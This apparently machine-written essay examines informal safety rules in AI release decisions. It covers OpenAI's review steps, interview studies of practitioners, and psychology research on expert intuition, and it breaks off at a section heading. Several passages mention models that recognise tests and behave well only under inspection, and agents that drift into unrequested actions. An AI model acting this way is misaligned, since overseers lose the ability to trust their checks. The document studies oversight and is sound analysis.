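# Rules of thumb in AI deployment decisions, and how they hold up when capabilities change

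## What is an informal safety rule, and where does it enter the decision to deploy an AI system?

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is an informal rule for making a judgement from an easily observed sign, without a full analysis of the case. In AI development, the judgement is usually that a system is safe enough to use or release. The sign might be that the system behaved well all afternoon, or that it is only a small update to one customers already have. Companies often cannot study each model from scratch before releasing it, so these rules save a great deal of time. But each rule depends on an assumption that its user seldom states and that may no longer be true of newer systems.

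People usually contrast informal safety rules with formal risk assessment, a documented procedure in which a company names possible harms, estimates their likelihood and severity, and compares the result with a stated limit. In practice the two overlap a lot.

### The terms of a release decision

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, inside the company that built it or with customers. Internal use counts because a company may run a model on its own code and computers well before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company account dated November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. A company therefore makes several decisions to deploy, and the public launch is the last of them.

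A capability is a task that a system can perform, together with how well it performs it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds "in specific conditions" to its definition, an important qualification because the same model may do far more with a better prompt, extra tools or further training. Researchers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do "elicitation". A novel capability is something a system can do that earlier systems could not do, or could not do reliably enough to matter.

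An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations now test agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out many steps with little or no human input in between. Testers often run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as using a sandbox or training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

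A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has set one at the point where a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021 did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted such thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it reviewed for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). After testing a model, a developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the safety tests and the developer's conclusions.

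### One review process, step by step

In May 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model. It lists the checks that OpenAI ran on a model before launch, and the list is unusually frank about where human judgement comes in.

The list opens with offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions without involving customers. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be to its users. Choosing the question sets takes judgement too, but most of those choices are made before a particular model comes up for review.

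Internal experts at OpenAI then spend a significant amount of time using each new model to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". The experts are experienced model designers who know the company's Model Spec (its published statement of how its models should behave) very well, and OpenAI grants that the work involves some "judgment and taste". OpenAI's description mentions no score or pass mark. The experts use the model and report whether it feels right, which is close to a pure rule of thumb.

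OpenAI's safety evaluations were the checks that could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but testers also looked at the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI had some evaluations for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. For its most advanced models, it also checked for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its faults. People choose which failures can block a launch, and OpenAI announced that it would start counting behaviour problems among them.

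Finally, a small number of users receive the new model in an A/B test. The company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. Starting the test also requires judgement, because it begins once staff believe the model may be an improvement.

Someone must then weigh the results of all these checks. There is little to decide when they all support the same conclusion, but if the scores are good and an experienced tester is uneasy, that person has to choose whether to trust the scores or the tester, and the May 2025 list contained no rule for that choice.

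For the gravest risks OpenAI has a more formal procedure, which it set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). (The description here follows version 2, of April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.) It works roughly like this:

- Staff decide whether the framework covers the model at all. It does if the deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. An internal body of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, settles doubtful cases.
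- A covered model goes through automated evaluations. For each of these the company has fixed in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold.
- The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, or that it has not, or that it needs deeper study, for instance by outside experts or in a laboratory.
- The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person can act without the group's participation, and the board can reverse the result.

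This procedure uses numbers, but people decide how to interpret them. OpenAI says the threshold decision reflects "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence, and its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, keeps that phrase. In the first step, which is the easiest to overlook, someone has to judge what a model might plausibly do before the tests that are meant to establish what it can do. At that point, they may be relying mostly on a rule of thumb.

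This isn't obviously a defect, since test results vary in quality and somebody has to weigh them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's argument that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while understanding of these risks is at an early stage. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A fixed number does make the last step more mechanical, but mainly because whoever picked the number has already made the judgement.

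### Five rules and what they assume

Five rules of thumb need separate examination, because each depends on a different premise and so can fail for a different reason.

| Rule of thumb | Observable sign | Conclusion | Unstated premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seems fine in use | Experienced staff or early users work with the model and notice nothing wrong | The model will behave well after release | The model behaves the same way later as it does under inspection, and a serious fault would show up in the time spent |
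| It resembles a released model | The new model is an update or a smaller copy of an earlier one, or scores about the same | The earlier safety verdict still applies | A small visible difference means a small difference in what the model can do and tends to do |
| It cannot do the dangerous thing | The model fails at a dangerous task in testing | Safeguards against that harm can wait | The testers brought out nearly everything the model can do, and users will not bring out more |
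| Nothing has gone wrong so far | The system has a period of use with no known accident | Further use will be just as safe | Future use will resemble past use, and somebody would have noticed an accident |
| The barrier will hold | A sandbox, a filter or a limit on permissions separates the model from outside systems | The model cannot cause harm outside, whatever it tries | The people who built the barrier foresaw what the model would try, and for how long |

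Written safety policies can include versions of these informal rules. The hands-on check is an official step in OpenAI's review, and the *Preparedness Framework* contains close counterparts to the other four.

OpenAI gave an example of the inability rule in April 2025, when it wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, but that it expected this to stop being true soon. The resemblance rule appears in a footnote, under which a model that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. If nobody looks closely at the new model because it resembles the old one, they may not find such a reason. The *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide to the commitments that AI companies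 can sign under the European Union's AI Act, describes a European version of the rule, under which signatories need not publish certain summaries for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI uses the same category to decide when it can leave a model's risk report unchanged.

OpenAI might accept a clean record as one kind of evidence that a model's values are sound. The record would be clean if user reports, monitoring and manual inspection of earlier deployments turned up no significant sign of failure. In the same document, the company warns that some new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, which is roughly the standard objection to relying on a clean record. OpenAI also allows an argument from barriers, that a model can't do harm because it has no channel through which to act. It proposes to support that argument with "canary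 evaluations", in which testers set the model against weaker versions of the security controls. If the model can't get past the weaker controls, that is some evidence that the real ones will hold.

The written versions differ from the bare rules mostly in having an exception or a test attached. This is an improvement as long as someone notices when the exception applies.

### Two ways for a system to change

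Sometimes a new system improves on an ability that people already knew about. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This kind of change has a direction and a rate, so anyone who relies on "it cannot do the dangerous thing" can, at least in principle, track how close the system is to being able to do it.

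In other cases a new kind of behaviour appears. The same report notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This harms a rule of thumb more than using up its margin does, because the sign the rule relies on may no longer indicate what it once did. A model that recognises a test may behave well throughout a hands-on check. The tester will then see what testers saw in earlier, simpler models, but the observation is now much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

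OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its two threshold levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new" route with no ready precedent.

The line between improving a known ability and gaining a new one is blurry, because a large enough improvement can let a system do jobs it couldn't do before. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and any single error ruins the job. If the errors are independent, it finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it finishes about 90% of the time. Someone testing single steps would measure a gain of less than one percentage point, even though people assigning whole jobs would find that the agent now finishes most of them.

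### What it means for a rule to hold up

A rule of thumb can pass an unsafe system, which is false reassurance, or flag a safe one, which is a false alarm. OpenAI wants its capability evaluations to limit both errors by having "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, so low recall means frequent false reassurance. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and false alarms lower it.

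The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of either. If 2 models in 200 are dangerous, a manager who approves all 200 is right 99% of the time but has approved both dangerous models.

A rule can also become less reliable without anyone applying it differently. Suppose a rule catches half of all dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If 2 of 200 models are dangerous, it passes 199 as safe, and one of those (0.5%) is dangerous. If capabilities grow until 20 of the 200 are dangerous, it passes 190 as safe, and 10 of those (about 5%) are dangerous. A "safe" verdict is now roughly ten times as likely to be wrong, even though the rule still catches the same share of dangerous models. If the new models also behave in ways that hide the sign the rule relies on, that share falls and the error rate rises further. So a rule holds up, in the sense that matters for deployment, if its "safe"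 verdicts remain about as trustworthy after capabilities change as they were before, and if it doesn't achieve this by flagging nearly everything.

What counts as an error depends on the company's threshold for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A model could therefore be correctly judged safe under the first standard but not under the second.

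The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm causes delay, expense and some loss of usefulness, while false reassurance about a severe danger could lead to deaths. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had reached it, even with no direct evidence that it had. This policy leads to more false alarms but fewer false reassurances. It also makes false alarms hard to count, because if a company adds safeguards and no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless from the start.

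## Which rules of thumb do practitioners use, and how do they come by them?

OpenAI's account of its launch reviews shows how one company chose to describe its informal checks. Since 2024, several research groups have asked people who make similar decisions what they look at and why. Most of them build products on language models that another company trained. They decide whether to ship a chatbot or accept a coding agent's work, but rarely whether to release a new model, so their rules overlap with the five described above but don't match them exactly.

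### What product teams look at before a launch

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, give the fullest list of what such people do. They interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The group included designers, engineers, data scientists, researchers and marketing staff, some at firms with fewer than five people and some at very large companies. Their products ranged from a system that writes up clinical conversations to a creative-writing assistant. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices and counted how many of the 19 people described each:

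- To evaluate the product itself, practitioners collected feedback from users (17), consulted experts in the field (15), ran automated tests (13) and did hands-on checks (12).
- To design their evaluations, they worked out criteria for a good answer (14), chose metrics (14) and tried to turn one-off methods into reusable tools (11).
- Inside their organisations, they got colleagues to agree on what they were measuring (13), argued for time and money to evaluate (10) and wrote methods down for later use (6).

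One participant called the hands-on checks "irreplaceable", and another ranked a designer's own impression as the most important evaluation. Yet only three people could explain with any clarity what they did during a check. The designer of the creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like that character speaking, and recorded a mark for it in a huge spreadsheet. She still described the result as "based on vibes". That seems right, since the spreadsheet only made her impressions easier to compare.

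Formal tests often gave these practitioners little evidence to check their impressions against. None of them used the large public benchmark suites (fixed sets of tasks with known answers) to judge a product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the job at hand.

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, found similar habits in a company with far more resources. They interviewed 26 people on Microsoft product teams, then emailed a survey to 12,878 of the company's staff. Of the 332 who responded, 182 went on to the questions about language models. Among the survey respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, and 46.5% said teams tend to choose metrics ad hoc. One engineer said the team simply picked the metrics it was interested in and ran the test.

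Two of the Microsoft survey's figures have changed meaning in a later citation. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the survey as showing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. But 76.6% is a share of people, not of effort. The survey reports 36.3% alongside the complaint that teams lack proper mechanisms or use them inconsistently, so that figure seems to be the share of people who have the problem.

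Teams at Microsoft use recognisable versions of two of the five rules in the earlier table. Every team that Nahar and colleagues interviewed released new features in stages. A feature goes first to an inner "ring" of users, often co-workers, and then to wider groups if no serious problems appear. This is the clean-record rule, sensibly adapted so that only a few people use the feature while its record is short. The barrier rule appeared in a weaker form. One engineer counted three guardrails around a product: the model's own training, an instruction telling the model to avoid certain questions, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues regard only the filter as a real guardrail and cite the engineer's count as an example of a false sense of security.

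That engineer's trust in the model's training also points to a rule missing from the table, roughly "someone else has already checked it". Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, list reliance on outside parties among the practices of developers who build software around ready-made models. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems in use. These developers generally knew how AI components fail, so ignorance of the risks doesn't explain why their practice was often inadequate, especially when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main complaint was too little policy and regulatory guidance. A developer who relies on the maker's tests assumes they covered something like the developer's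 own use, but the maker of a general-purpose model can't have anticipated every use.

### Rules for accepting an agent's work

Agents add another decision, because someone has to accept or reject what the agent did, often many times a day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 who used coding agents at least weekly. Most had been programming for seven years or more. When reviewing finished work, they relied on four heuristics:

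- If the agent's plan looks right, the work probably followed the plan.
- If the code passes its tests, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the output, or at the agent's own summary, will show whether something is wrong.
- When the developer doesn't know the area, it is reasonable to trust the agent. One participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

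The developers knew some of the weak points of their rules of thumb. Several said that relying on test results works only if the tests are good, and one of them thought that if the tests were guaranteed, nobody would need to read the code. Another estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time and sounds just as confident when it is wrong, which is a concern for anyone who judges the work by the agent's plan or summary.

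The rule of trusting the agent in areas they don't know well looks like the weakest of the four, because developers rely on it where they are least able to notice an error. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Other groups describe nearly the opposite rule. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who said they use AI for work they know how to review and avoid it where they can't judge the answer. Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, follow a roughly similar rule. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reported that the company had surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 interviews. According to Anthropic, the engineers tended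 to hand over work that was low-stakes, boring, or easy to "sniff-check" for correctness. Most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

Junior developers may really be more careful than experienced ones, but a stated policy may also be stricter than what people do when busy. Bastos and Ribeiro noticed that their participants tended to deny that they themselves depended on AI, which is a reason to treat the stated policy with some caution.

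People who build agents for others seem to focus more on limiting what a misjudged agent can do than on judging each agent correctly. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or on trial. Of those systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Interviewed teams gave agents read-only access, or released them to their own staff first because mistakes there were less serious. The teams said they put quality ahead of security, and that security came mostly from design choices like these. This is another use of the barrier rule, though limiting an agent's steps and having a person read its output make a stronger barrier than instructing it to behave.

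Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed systems rely on people to check outputs. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so 74% is about 23 of them, and sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from roughly 57% to 86%. The interviews broadly support this finding, since 15 of the 20 teams used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, trials and monitoring instead.

### How a rule forms

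None of these researchers followed a rule from its first use until it became a habit. Taken together, though, their interviews support parts of a plausible sequence:

1. A team has to ship before it can test thoroughly. The studies document this well. Nahar and colleagues report that some teams avoided automation in order to move quickly and ran into drawbacks later. One of the people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described what happens when an evaluator finds a problem late and has no solution to offer: everyone agrees to go live and deal with it afterwards.
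2. Somebody finds a sign that is cheap to observe. This is also well documented, often in the users' own words. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that looking at test results is easier than going through the code.
3. The product ships and the outcome is acceptable. Here the evidence gets thin. There are individual stories, such as the Go developer's ("it worked"), but none of these studies systematically compared a rule's verdicts with what happened afterwards. The outcome can also be slow to appear, which matters because expert intuition depends on feedback. Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents whose errors show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. "Acceptable" may often mean just that nobody complained, though that is an inference.
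4. The team does the same thing next time. Developers do describe acquiring a feel for what an agent gets right "almost all the time". But these are recollections from single interviews, so they can't show whether a team's checks get lighter after each success (the drift that sociologists call normalization of deviance).
5. Colleagues pick the rule up. The studies document this in part. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews kept a shared record of prompts and described the aim as "operationalizing your own vibe", and Microsoft gives its teams standard tools and default lists of things to block. A developer who read an agent's plan and skipped the steps in between defended the habit by saying "That's what everyone does".

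If a rule lost its conditions along the way, the most damage would come at the last step, when a newcomer learns it. The newcomer might learn that passing tests means the code is fine, without learning that this held because a colleague had written the tests with great care. None of the studies tested whether this happens, but it's a reasonable guess, especially as only 6 of the 19 practitioners described writing their methods down.

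Some rules begin with a failure, so the sequence also makes success look more important than it is. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone, because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Another noticed that after half an hour or an hour, an agent began doing things the developer hadn't asked for. A few participants took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble.

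People also carry rules over from older work. At Microsoft, some engineers treated evaluations of language models like unit tests, the small automated checks in ordinary software that all have to pass. A colleague explained that 63 failures on a benchmark could be fine, because they showed the system's limits.

A rule's origin probably affects how well it holds up when systems change. The developer who distrusts long runs knows which fault to look for, so they can notice if a newer agent no longer has it and relax the rule, having lost only some time. Someone whose rule comes from uneventful launches has no particular fault to look for when the system changes, and may go on trusting the old sign until something breaks. A habit carried over from ordinary software may rest on a premise that was never true of language models.

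### Would better metrics make informal checks unnecessary?

One view is that people rely on their impressions only because good measurements don't exist yet. Van der Maden and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues, who studied specialists in text generation before the current wave of products, described an "in-between phase" in which practitioners used whatever they could find. Nahar and colleagues seem inclined to agree, since they list manual testing among the problems and call it labour-intensive and inefficient.

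Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks may be a necessary adaptation to how language models behave, and that researchers should support and systematise them rather than replace them. They point out that a general-purpose model's good benchmark score gives little assurance about a particular use. Outputs vary from one run to the next, and users disagree about which outputs are good. Familiar metrics produce numbers with no obvious next step, and new evaluation tools can take more effort to learn than they seem worth.

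The study's best-documented problem is that evaluation results come without a clear next step, which 17 of its 19 participants described. One participant's team measured "groundedness", meaning whether a chatbot's answers are supported by the documents it draws on. The participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 and whether it would withdraw the product for a bad score, and got no answer to the second question. The team needed to decide in advance what it would do about a bad score, and a better metric wouldn't have helped much with that. Hands-on checks usually lack such a decision too.

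The argument from unpredictability is harder to assess because "unpredictable" covers two different problems. One is that users disagree about what a good answer is, in which case people have to make the judgement and no metric can replace them. The other is that the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The remedy then is to run the prompt many times, which software does much better than a person. This kind of randomness makes a short hands-on check less trustworthy. If a serious fault appears in 1 answer out of 100, independently each time, a tester who reads 50 answers has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

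Even where human judgement is needed, the team's own judgement may not be enough. One participant recalled a chatbot that a young Black woman found patronising. Nobody on the team had noticed the fault, and they learned of it by asking someone else. A numerical score might well have missed it too.

Van der Maden and colleagues also suggest that manual checks may be inherent to the technology, because they keep appearing across studies. But shortages of time and money would produce the same pattern. Eleven of their participants were trying to make their methods more systematic, and one dismissed the team's existing approach as "not at all scientific". The researchers acknowledge this weakness and say that treating some of the difficulties as fundamental reflects their own analytical perspective.

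Dhanorkar and colleagues had a smaller version of the same dispute while analysing their interviews. One researcher saw the developers' heuristics as risky shortcuts, and another saw them as ways of coping. They went back to the data and settled on describing the heuristics as "imperfect-yet-necessary". The case that some shortcut is necessary is persuasive, because a developer who read everything an agent wrote would gain little from using it. But the shortcuts these developers chose may not catch the faults that matter, and the researchers leave open which ones are worth keeping.

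Some work published in 2026 suggests that human judgment and automated evaluation can be combined. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) breaks informal testing down into what people choose to test and how they judge the response, and builds a trial evaluation system with the same two parts. *AlphaEval* (2026) turns the requirements of companies that use agents into automated, repeatable tasks, while accepting that experts in each field define quality and that the criteria keep changing. In both cases, people still choose the standard, and software does some of the repetitive work. Pan and colleagues likewise expect that human checking could remain a deliberate part of agent design.

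Informal judgement will probably keep a role in deciding what counts as good, but the case for using it to decide that a system is safe is much weaker. Most of the examples in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews concern qualities such as tone, relevance and accuracy, which a person can often recognise in a single answer. But a rare and severe fault may never appear in the answers that person reads.

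### Who is missing from the studies

The people in these studies mostly work with models they can't retrain, and they judge whole products. Few would have to ask whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. The interviews therefore offer little evidence about the inability rule, which decisions about the gravest risks often depend on.

The researchers also recruited largely through their own networks and had to rely on what people said they do. Twelve of the 17 developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They hadn't planned this, but confidentiality agreements and competition made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. Both obstacles are presumably worse at the companies that train the most capable models.

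The findings about agents are dated too. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed named Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 among the best models available at the time, and newer models have since replaced both. The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked, and the researchers suspect this was because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. A glance at the result may be enough for such tasks, but it would be much riskier with an agent that works unsupervised all night. We can't tell from the interviews whether developers changed this habit as agents began to take on longer work.

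No published interview study appears to follow a release decision inside a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models. Anthropic's research on its own staff comes close, but it covers which tasks engineers hand to Claude. Outside assessors have begun to review how frontier developers manage the risks of using AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest such reviews are feasible and useful, although the pilots were limited in scope and left out some safety-critical uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Until outside assessors publish more, most of the evidence about how frontier developers decide comes from system cards, investigations after incidents, and the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

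## When does experience make a rule of thumb reliable?

Practitioners seem to learn many of their rules of thumb by working with earlier systems. Psychologists have long studied when experience produces skill rather than just confidence. Their subjects were nurses, firefighters, investors and tennis fans, not AI developers, but two lines of this research give fairly specific answers. Together they suggest four conditions that a rule of thumb about AI systems has to meet to be reliable.

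### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In 2009, Kahneman and Klein, psychologists from rival schools, published a joint answer to this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They wrote that they had expected to disagree about many things but found that they mostly agreed.

Gary Klein belongs to the school of naturalistic decision making, which studies experts at work and tends to admire them. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues studied how fire company commanders make decisions under time pressure. The commanders seldom compared options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and turned to another plan only if they couldn't fix the first. They could work this way because they had learned to recognise many patterns from more than a decade of real and imagined fires.

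Daniel Kahneman belonged to the heuristics-and-biases school, which mostly runs experiments to look for errors in judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as certain. He called this unfounded confidence the "illusion of validity".

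The two men agreed that skilled intuition needs two things:

- The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
- The person needs a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care have both valid cues and practice in using them. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders and people who make long-term political forecasts lack valid cues, however much they practise. Philip Tetlock studied such political forecasts over many years and found that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

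The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew. Researchers had to take them through particular incidents to find the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. So an expert's inability to explain a judgement doesn't show that the judgement is bad. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and only 3 could clearly explain their hands-on checks. On Kahneman and Klein's account, this is weak evidence of whether the checks are reliable, because skilled judges often can't name their cues and unskilled ones are even less likely to.

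Kahneman and Klein argue that people have no inner signal that separates a sound intuition from a faulty one, so feeling confident in a rule of thumb doesn't show that it is reliable. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, and weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. It is safer to ask whether the environment has valid cues and whether the person has had the chance to learn them.

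Experience can make a person's judgment reliable on one task but not on another. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much less so at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. By the same reasoning, a model designer who reliably notices a change in a chatbot's tone may have no skill in judging whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

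People who evaluate AI have started to cite these conditions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at the company Forum AI, for turning expert judgement into automated tests. It says that medicine, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment arguably include tasks that meet the conditions. That may be generous, since James Shanteau's 1992 review, which both papers cite, put intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. Both views could be right, because professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not others. But doctors get their feedback from patients, which doesn't necessarily teach them how AI models fail. Goldfarb and colleagues' trial, on AI answers about the news, measures how well software reproduces the experts'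 consensus, but not whether the experts are right.

### When a simple rule fits its environment

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues focus on the rule rather than the person using it. They define a heuristic as a procedure that ignores some of the available information, and they argue that its accuracy depends on the environment in which it is used. In *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007), Todd and Gigerenzer illustrate this with the economist Herbert Simon's comparison of the mind and the world to the two blades of a pair of scissors, which must be examined together to explain how they cut.

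One example is the rule "if you have heard of only one of two tennis players, predict that this player will win". When researchers pooled what novices recognised, the rule correctly predicted the winner in 72% of men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for the tournament experts' ratings. The rule works because people talk about successful players. It would fail wherever fame had some other source, and people seem to sense this, since few would infer that Chernobyl is a large city from having heard of it.

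Simple rules can also be more accurate than elaborate calculation. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews a comparison of three methods across 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, estimates how much weight to give each cue. "Tallying" counts the cues favoring each option, weighting them equally. "Take-the-best" checks cues from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that separates the two options. It used an average of only 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Regression fit the known cases best, but both simple rules were more accurate on new ones.

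The explanation is a standard result in statistics, which splits a method's prediction error into three parts:

Total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

If a method is given many samples from the same source, its bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of its estimates. Its variance is how much those estimates change from sample to sample, and noise is the variation in the data that no method can predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days, because the very flexible ones also fitted random variation in the sample. A simple rule can therefore predict better than a more flexible method, despite some bias, if it has much less variance. This advantage grows as data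 become scarcer or noisier.

In an artificial environment whose cues were unrelated, the take-the-best heuristic performed worse than a more laborious version that adjusted for connections between cues. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) accordingly treats the performance of heuristics in an uncertain world as something that can only be established by testing.

This research supports hands-on checks less than it may seem to. The rules that beat regression were written procedures, which the researchers applied identically to every case. Kahneman and Klein name inconsistency as a major weakness of informal judgement, since people shown the same case twice often reach different conclusions. A short fixed checklist resembles take-the-best, unlike a session in which each tester tries whatever comes to mind. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that psychologists explain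 behaviour with labels so vague that they fit any result. "It seems fine" has the same fault until someone specifies what would count as not fine.

### Four conditions

Neither school published the following list, but each item comes out of their arguments or examples:

1. The sign still goes with the outcome.
2. People learn quickly and clearly whether their past verdicts were right.
3. The new case belongs to the population on which they learned the rule.
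4. The system does not itself respond to the sign.

A new capability can break the link between a sign and an outcome without removing the sign. Suppose an older coding model wrote clumsy code when a task was too hard for it, so tidy code was a fair sign of correct code. A newer model writes tidy code whether or not it is correct, but the tidiness still reassures a reviewer. In the Chernobyl example, people drop the recognition rule because they know why they have heard of the place. This suggests that a reviewer who knows why tidiness used to indicate correctness has a better chance of noticing when it no longer does.

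How soon developers learn of a harm depends heavily on what kind of harm it is. If a chatbot becomes rude, users will probably complain within days. If it gives useful help to someone planning an attack, the developer may learn of it years later or never. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while news of their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They think this makes people overconfident, because they carry the confidence earned on short-term judgements over to long-term ones. New capabilities can make AI developers overconfident in the same way. An agent that works on a project for a week can make an early mistake that nobody discovers until the project is in use, and by then the team may have approved several more agents on the same grounds.

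The reliability of a rule of thumb depends partly on how closely the setting where people learn it matches the setting where they apply it. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call a learning environment "kind" when the information in the two settings matches closely, and "wicked" when it doesn't. A fire commander who has learned on ordinary buildings can be wrong about a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. In a simpler case, a fielder catches a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This works only once the ball is well up in the air. Just after the ball is hit, the fielder has to run so that its image rises at a constant rate instead.

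A fielder running to catch a ball can see where it is and adjust. Klein considers recognising an unfamiliar situation part of real expertise, but people can do this only if the situation looks unfamiliar. A new model may appear in the same chat window as the old one, under nearly the same name. Testers who learned their rules on a chatbot that only answered questions may not realise how little those rules cover once the same product can run programs and send messages.

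Kahneman and Klein don't list the last condition separately, but two of their examples point to it. One is the stock market, where any public sign that a share will rise leads traders to buy, which moves the price and makes the sign useless. The other is a doctor in the early twentieth century who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches would have seemed extremely accurate because he was infecting the patients he checked.

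Fires and infections don't change their behaviour because an expert is watching for a particular sign, so fire commanders and nurses can take that for granted. AI developers can't, because if they keep the versions of a model that pass a check and discard or retrain the rest, they will tend to end up with models that pass. Some of those will be safer, and others will merely lack the faults that the check can detect. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the check. A model that can detect when it is being tested could pass more directly, by behaving differently during the test.

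### How a check can lose accuracy without changing

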